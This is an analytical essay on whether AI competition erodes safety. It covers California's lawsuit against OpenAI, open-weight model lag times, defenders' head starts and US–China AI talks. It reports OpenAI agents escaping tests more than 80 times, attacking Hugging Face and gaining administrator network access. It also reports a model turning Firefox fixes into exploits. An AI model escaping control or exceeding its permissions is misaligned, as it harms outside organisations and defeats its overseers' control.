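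California accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices, including misleading statements about safety, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state also argues that the company's testing is a public nuisance, because the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of unsafe tests. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, though not all of these incidents were cyberattacks on outsiders.

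OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that California was singling out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI developer has found, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack. No court has ruled on the claims.

California is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, a single defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count differently, for example by the number of customers misled. The state also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. Either could cost OpenAI far more than the penalties, and having to change its practices could slow it down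 while its competitors carried on.

The lawsuit is not yet good evidence that competition caused the attack. Bonta alleges that OpenAI put growth first, but a company may want to grow quickly even without a close rival. The allegations reported so far also do not identify a safeguard that OpenAI dropped to beat Google or Anthropic.

### Why companies held back

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic came after their own models had escaped from tests. Even directors who cared only about money might have stopped, because a second attack on an outside company would bring more lawsuits and both companies had to protect their own systems. California alleges that OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to critical parts of the company's network.

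OpenAI faced legal risks beyond California's lawsuit. Days before California sued, Public Citizen and other non-profits had asked a court to halt further AI development by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, according to Sostav, a Russian trade publication. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia is suing OpenAI over a school shooting. Regulation also gave OpenAI reason to be careful. Its May 2026 governance framework had already set out how it assesses catastrophic risks under Californian and European law.

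The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because it followed internal tests and not an accident involving that model. But OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny by then, and customers had reason to want a more reliable product. Conscience may have played a part in all these decisions. It would be easier to recognise if a company gave up something valuable before an accident, when neither customers nor courts were demanding it. Anthropic originally promised to do that by pausing, but it withdrew the promise five months before the attack on Hugging Face.

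Rivalry can also encourage precautions. Altman's promise to admit evaluators came on the same day as Amodei's, which fits Amodei's claim that a careful company can push others to follow. OpenAI's weaker terms suggest that rivalry affects what companies announce more than what they then do.

Nearly all of this restraint concerned loss of control. The models that prompted the pauses had acted without permission, and no criminal had misused them. A company has strong reasons of its own to stop its agents from escaping, but it bears little of the harm if a stranger uses its model to attack a hospital. The pauses therefore provide little evidence about whether competition weakens safeguards against misuse.

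### What would prove that a rival caused a shortcut

A persuasive case would need four kinds of dated record:

- a test plan or release standard from before the rival's move, showing what the company had intended to do
- messages or minutes showing when the decision-makers learned of the rival's move
- a later decision to drop, shorten or weaken a particular precaution, with the rival given as the reason
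- evidence that the company did not replace the precaution with something equally good.

OpenAI sped up the launch of GPT-5.2 after Google released Gemini 3, but no published test plan shows that it cut a precaution. The Financial Times reported shorter tests, but outsiders can't check whether the automated tests were as thorough as longer ones. Anthropic said it changed its policy because of competition, but it gave up a promise about what it would do in the future.

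The case would be stronger if a company usually spent six weeks testing a model for biological dangers but spent two weeks whenever a rival had just launched one, because a shortage of staff or money would then be a less likely explanation. To make this comparison, researchers would need the dates of many tests, including those for models that the company never released.

California's lawsuit could reveal some of these records, because each side in an American civil case can demand relevant documents from the other. The most useful would be from the period before July when OpenAI was deciding how to isolate its test environment. If engineers asked for another month and managers refused because a competitor was about to launch, Bonta would have strong evidence. If nobody noticed the flaws, poor security was a more likely cause than competition.

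## How long leads last and whether governments are racing

A company that skips a safety test to get ahead gains little if its rival catches up a few weeks later. A "lead" can mean how long someone stays in front or how many months or years behind the next competitor is. The United States has been ahead of China in AI for years, but only by months. It had the atomic bomb four years before any other country.

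### Weeks for a model, months for a company

Epoch AI, a research organisation, ranks models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests. GPT-4 led for almost a year. Seventeen models have led since, for a median of about seven weeks. The table lists the six longest leads.

| Model | Developer | Reached the top | Days there |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
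| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 96 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 98 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 61 |

A company can lead for longer than any one of its models does. The dates show that o1 took the lead directly from o1-mini, so OpenAI led for at least 194 consecutive days. Epoch also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. Seven weeks is therefore a fair estimate of how soon a better model appears, but it understates how long a company keeps its advantage.

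### How far behind the open-weight models are

For misuse, the lead over open-weight models matters more, because those models have no lasting safeguards. Epoch AI estimated that this lead averaged four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the most recent date when the world's leading model was not clearly better.

"Not clearly better" is an easy standard to meet. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open-weight model must score higher outright, the average lag is six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which China's Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out five months earlier. Kimi K2.6 had therefore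 still not caught up on the stricter standard, although the two scores' margins of error overlap widely.

The true gap may be larger by either standard. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. Companies also do not always release their best models, and Epoch can only rank models that have enough public results.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the gap in hacking skills between open-weight and closed models. AISI gave two Chinese open-weight models 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and looked for older closed models with similar results. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

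The gap was wider on AISI's cyber range The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier, and this result sets the upper end of AISI's headline estimate of four to seven months. V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier, so the estimate understates its lag. GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11 of 32, while Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in some of its runs two months before GLM-5.2 appeared.

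AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so a determined attacker might get somewhat better results from them.

Lower prices also narrow the gap. At advertised rates, a long run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either of the two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Extra attempts help when success depends partly on luck, but not when the model can never complete a necessary step.

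| Measurement | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the strict standard |
| AISI, models released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro in 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

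The October figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for GLM-5.3, the successor to the model AISI tested. It casts some doubt on AISI's finding that the cyber gap was narrowing, although the two organisations used different tests and their ranges overlap. An earlier summary, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, put the general gap at four to eight months.

The methods also measure slightly different things. AISI counts the months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight one that matches it. Epoch's general measure averages the gap over every day, including the days between open-weight releases. If an open-weight model arrives four months behind and no better one appears for another two months, the gap Epoch counts has grown to six months by then. AISI's method is more useful for defenders, who need to know how long they have before a particular ability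 becomes free to download.

A lag measured in months can also obscure a large difference in ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI then jointly tested Kimi K3. According to The Decoder, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and it helped with attacks without refusing. AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict how soon an open-weight model would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

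These measurements support the competition argument's claim that rivals will reach the same capabilities anyway, at least when they can follow the leader. They are harder to reconcile with its claim that arriving first gives a lasting advantage. Anyone who relies on a six-month lead needs to explain how they would use it.

### How followers catch up

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning skills. It describes DeepSeek's R1, released four months after OpenAI previewed o1, as the first really capable open reasoning model, though R1 did not fully catch up. Open-weight developers had needed more than a year to match GPT-4. They may have moved faster with reasoning models because, as Arbel and Tokson argue, o1 had shown them which approach worked.

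Distillation gives the follower more than a hint. Anthropic has complained about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Alibaba. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI.

The number of exchanges in such a campaign measures how much the copier collected, not how much its model improved. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have skilled researchers who might have made much of the same progress without copying. To separate the two causes, someone would need to train similar models with and without the copied answers, and only the Chinese companies could do that with their own models.

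The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind on hacking. If American models refuse most requests for attacks, a developer copying them would get few such answers to train on. But Anthropic found in experiments that distillation could improve a model's cyber skills even when the copied conversations hardly mentioned the subject. Both can be true if distillation transfers only some of those skills.

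A leader has more control over its lead when followers depend more on distillation, because it can close suspicious accounts or keep its best model private for longer. But each new model it releases gives followers better answers to copy. If Chinese developers mostly rely on their own research, restricting access would gain the leader much less time.

### What defenders can do with a head start

The best defensive argument for being first is that a careful developer can let defenders use a dangerous model before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview. Partners in its Project Glasswing were already using the model to find and fix software flaws when the company announced it in April 2026.

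Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. The timing fits Anthropic's account, but GPT-5.5 was also released in April, and some organisations may have looked harder for flaws after the publicity.

These figures also count disclosures, not fixes installed on people's computers. Attackers might never have tried to exploit some of the 1,500 flaws.

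A lead of a few months is long enough only if software companies can find and repair flaws, and their customers can install the repairs, before an open-weight model matches the restricted one. Suppose, for illustration, that a company spends 30 days finding flaws with the restricted model and 60 days repairing them, and its customers take another 45 days to install the repairs, for a total of 135 days. The measured lead ranges from four to seven months. If the open-weight model arrives after four months, or about 120 days, the customers will still need about 15 more days. If it arrives after seven months, they will have finished about 75 days earlier.

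Security fixes can also help attackers. Developers of Firefox, a web browser with public source code, publish some fixes before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. If a frontier model helps defenders fix hundreds of flaws, attackers with a weaker model can therefore use those fixes to develop attacks, unless users receive the updates quickly.

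Open-weight models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

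Early access for defenders is a good reason to want a careful company in front. If a reckless developer had built Mythos Preview first and published the weights, defenders would have had no head start. But early access is not a reason for the careful company to go faster. Defenders benefit from the time between the arrival of the restricted model and that of a freely available one, and they would benefit just as much if both arrived a year later.

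Each new frontier model also gives defenders a limited time before an open-weight model catches up with it. At a rate of one new leader every seven weeks, three or four more will have appeared by then. Not all of them will add a dangerous ability, but when one does, defenders have to start on the next set of flaws before they have finished with the last.

Governments have so far paid more attention to new capabilities in closed frontier models than to their later spread to open-source models. According to The Next Web, a new voluntary White House scheme reviews some closed frontier models for cyber risks but reportedly leaves out open-source ones.

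### Whether Washington is racing

A congressional commission wanted a Manhattan Project for AI. The original project had one product, one employer and a wartime enemy, whereas American AI still has several competing companies, and official policy towards China has mixed rivalry with trade.

The United States and China are clearly competing over AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying in September 2026 that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes". On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in foreign data centres. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi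 agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Yet the United States also lets China buy Nvidia's H200, the company's second-tier AI chip, under licence. Supplying a rival this way would be odd in a race for survival. It makes more sense if Washington wants to stay ahead while American companies earn money from China.

Measurements of AI models suggest that the American lead over China is less than a year. ChinaTalk estimated six to seven months, and the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, are about four to seven months behind. Trump told reporters that the lead is "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people say two. He may have been thinking of chips, where Bessent believes that China is probably many years behind.

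Trump said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Amodei draws nearly the opposite conclusion from a lead. Under his rule, a lead as long as Trump claims would let democracies slow down for the year or two that Amodei wants for safety work.

Not all American politicians agree with the president. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to a 22 November essay by Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. Wang, who had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy* the year before, found it "hard to imagine" that people could keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than themselves.

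### What China appears to want

The Chinese government's public statements since its 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI have mostly been about economic growth and shared rules. At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang called AI a new driver of growth and warned that it must not become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. InfoCom's *Παγκόσμιο σχέδιο δράσης για την AI από την Κίνα* (2025) reports that he also promised to share open-source technology, particularly with developing countries.

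That November, President Xi Jinping promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which Chinese officials want to base in Shanghai. He said it could make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Speeches to foreign governments are weak evidence of a country's plans, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed.

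What China does is better evidence, but analysts can read most of it in two ways.

| Evidence | As part of a race for dominance | As something more ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies publish the weights of strong models | It undercuts the American companies' profits | A country that wanted a monopoly would keep its best models secret |
| Chinese companies order few H200 chips | China is building its own supply for a long struggle | China is not desperate for computing power |
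| Companies distil American models | China will use any method to catch up | It is a cheap way to make a competitive product |
| The army wants AI to speed up its decisions | China seeks a decisive military advantage | It is adopting available technology, as the Pentagon is |
| Beijing proposes a world AI body | It wants to restrain the United States and win allies | It wants rules that it has helped to write |

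Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army hopes to gain an advantage by acting faster than its adversaries. Bessent attributes the small number of H200 orders to China's efforts to build its own chip industry.

This evidence fits a country that wants to catch up, sell its products and stop depending on American suppliers. It fits less well with a national race to superintelligence, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh shares this view. Publishing model weights is the hardest fact to explain if the country is racing, because American companies and armed forces can download them too. But none of this evidence would reveal a secret military project, and a country that is catching up may decide to race once it gets close.

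If the best Chinese developers all stopped releasing model weights at about the same time, that would be evidence that governments are racing. Alibaba already offers some of its stronger models, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus, only as a service, according to Epoch's records. That is weak evidence on its own, because American companies do the same to charge for access.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments began talking seriously about AI in 2026. After Trump visited Beijing in May, China confirmed that they would hold a formal dialogue on governing the technology. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both were worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. Rivals can discuss this more easily than military power, because neither gains from such misuse. An institute at Fudan University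 (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising, though a Chinese state university might be expected to say so after a summit that its government had hosted.

In Washington in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, discuss how to keep people in control of AI, and alert each other directly to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his wish to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

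Such a channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. If agents escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take this for an attack by the US government. A quick message could explain what had happened, though Beijing would still have to believe it. But VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted on 13 November that Bessent had not said whether the channel was working.

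Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip restrictions. The Chinese summary of the talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, which was the most specific result of the talks.

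VOA points out that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave a vaguer account. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a passage from it in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". The passage is compatible with Bessent's version but doesn't mention the armed forces.

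Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. He first said people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation" should start without a person. The second version is much narrower, because it would cover the order to launch an invasion but not necessarily a drone that picks its own target once the invasion has begun. Neither version defines "involved", so an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds might count as involved.

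Liao welcomed the agreement but wants clear rules on which decisions people must make themselves, because commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also pointed out that nobody has yet worked out concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and it doesn't limit how fast either country may develop AI. The planned exchange of testing methods is more relevant to the dispute about racing. If both countries tested for the same dangerous abilities before a release, a cautious developer would have less reason to fear that its foreign rival was skipping those tests. The exchange would have to include Chinese open-weight developers to help against misuse.
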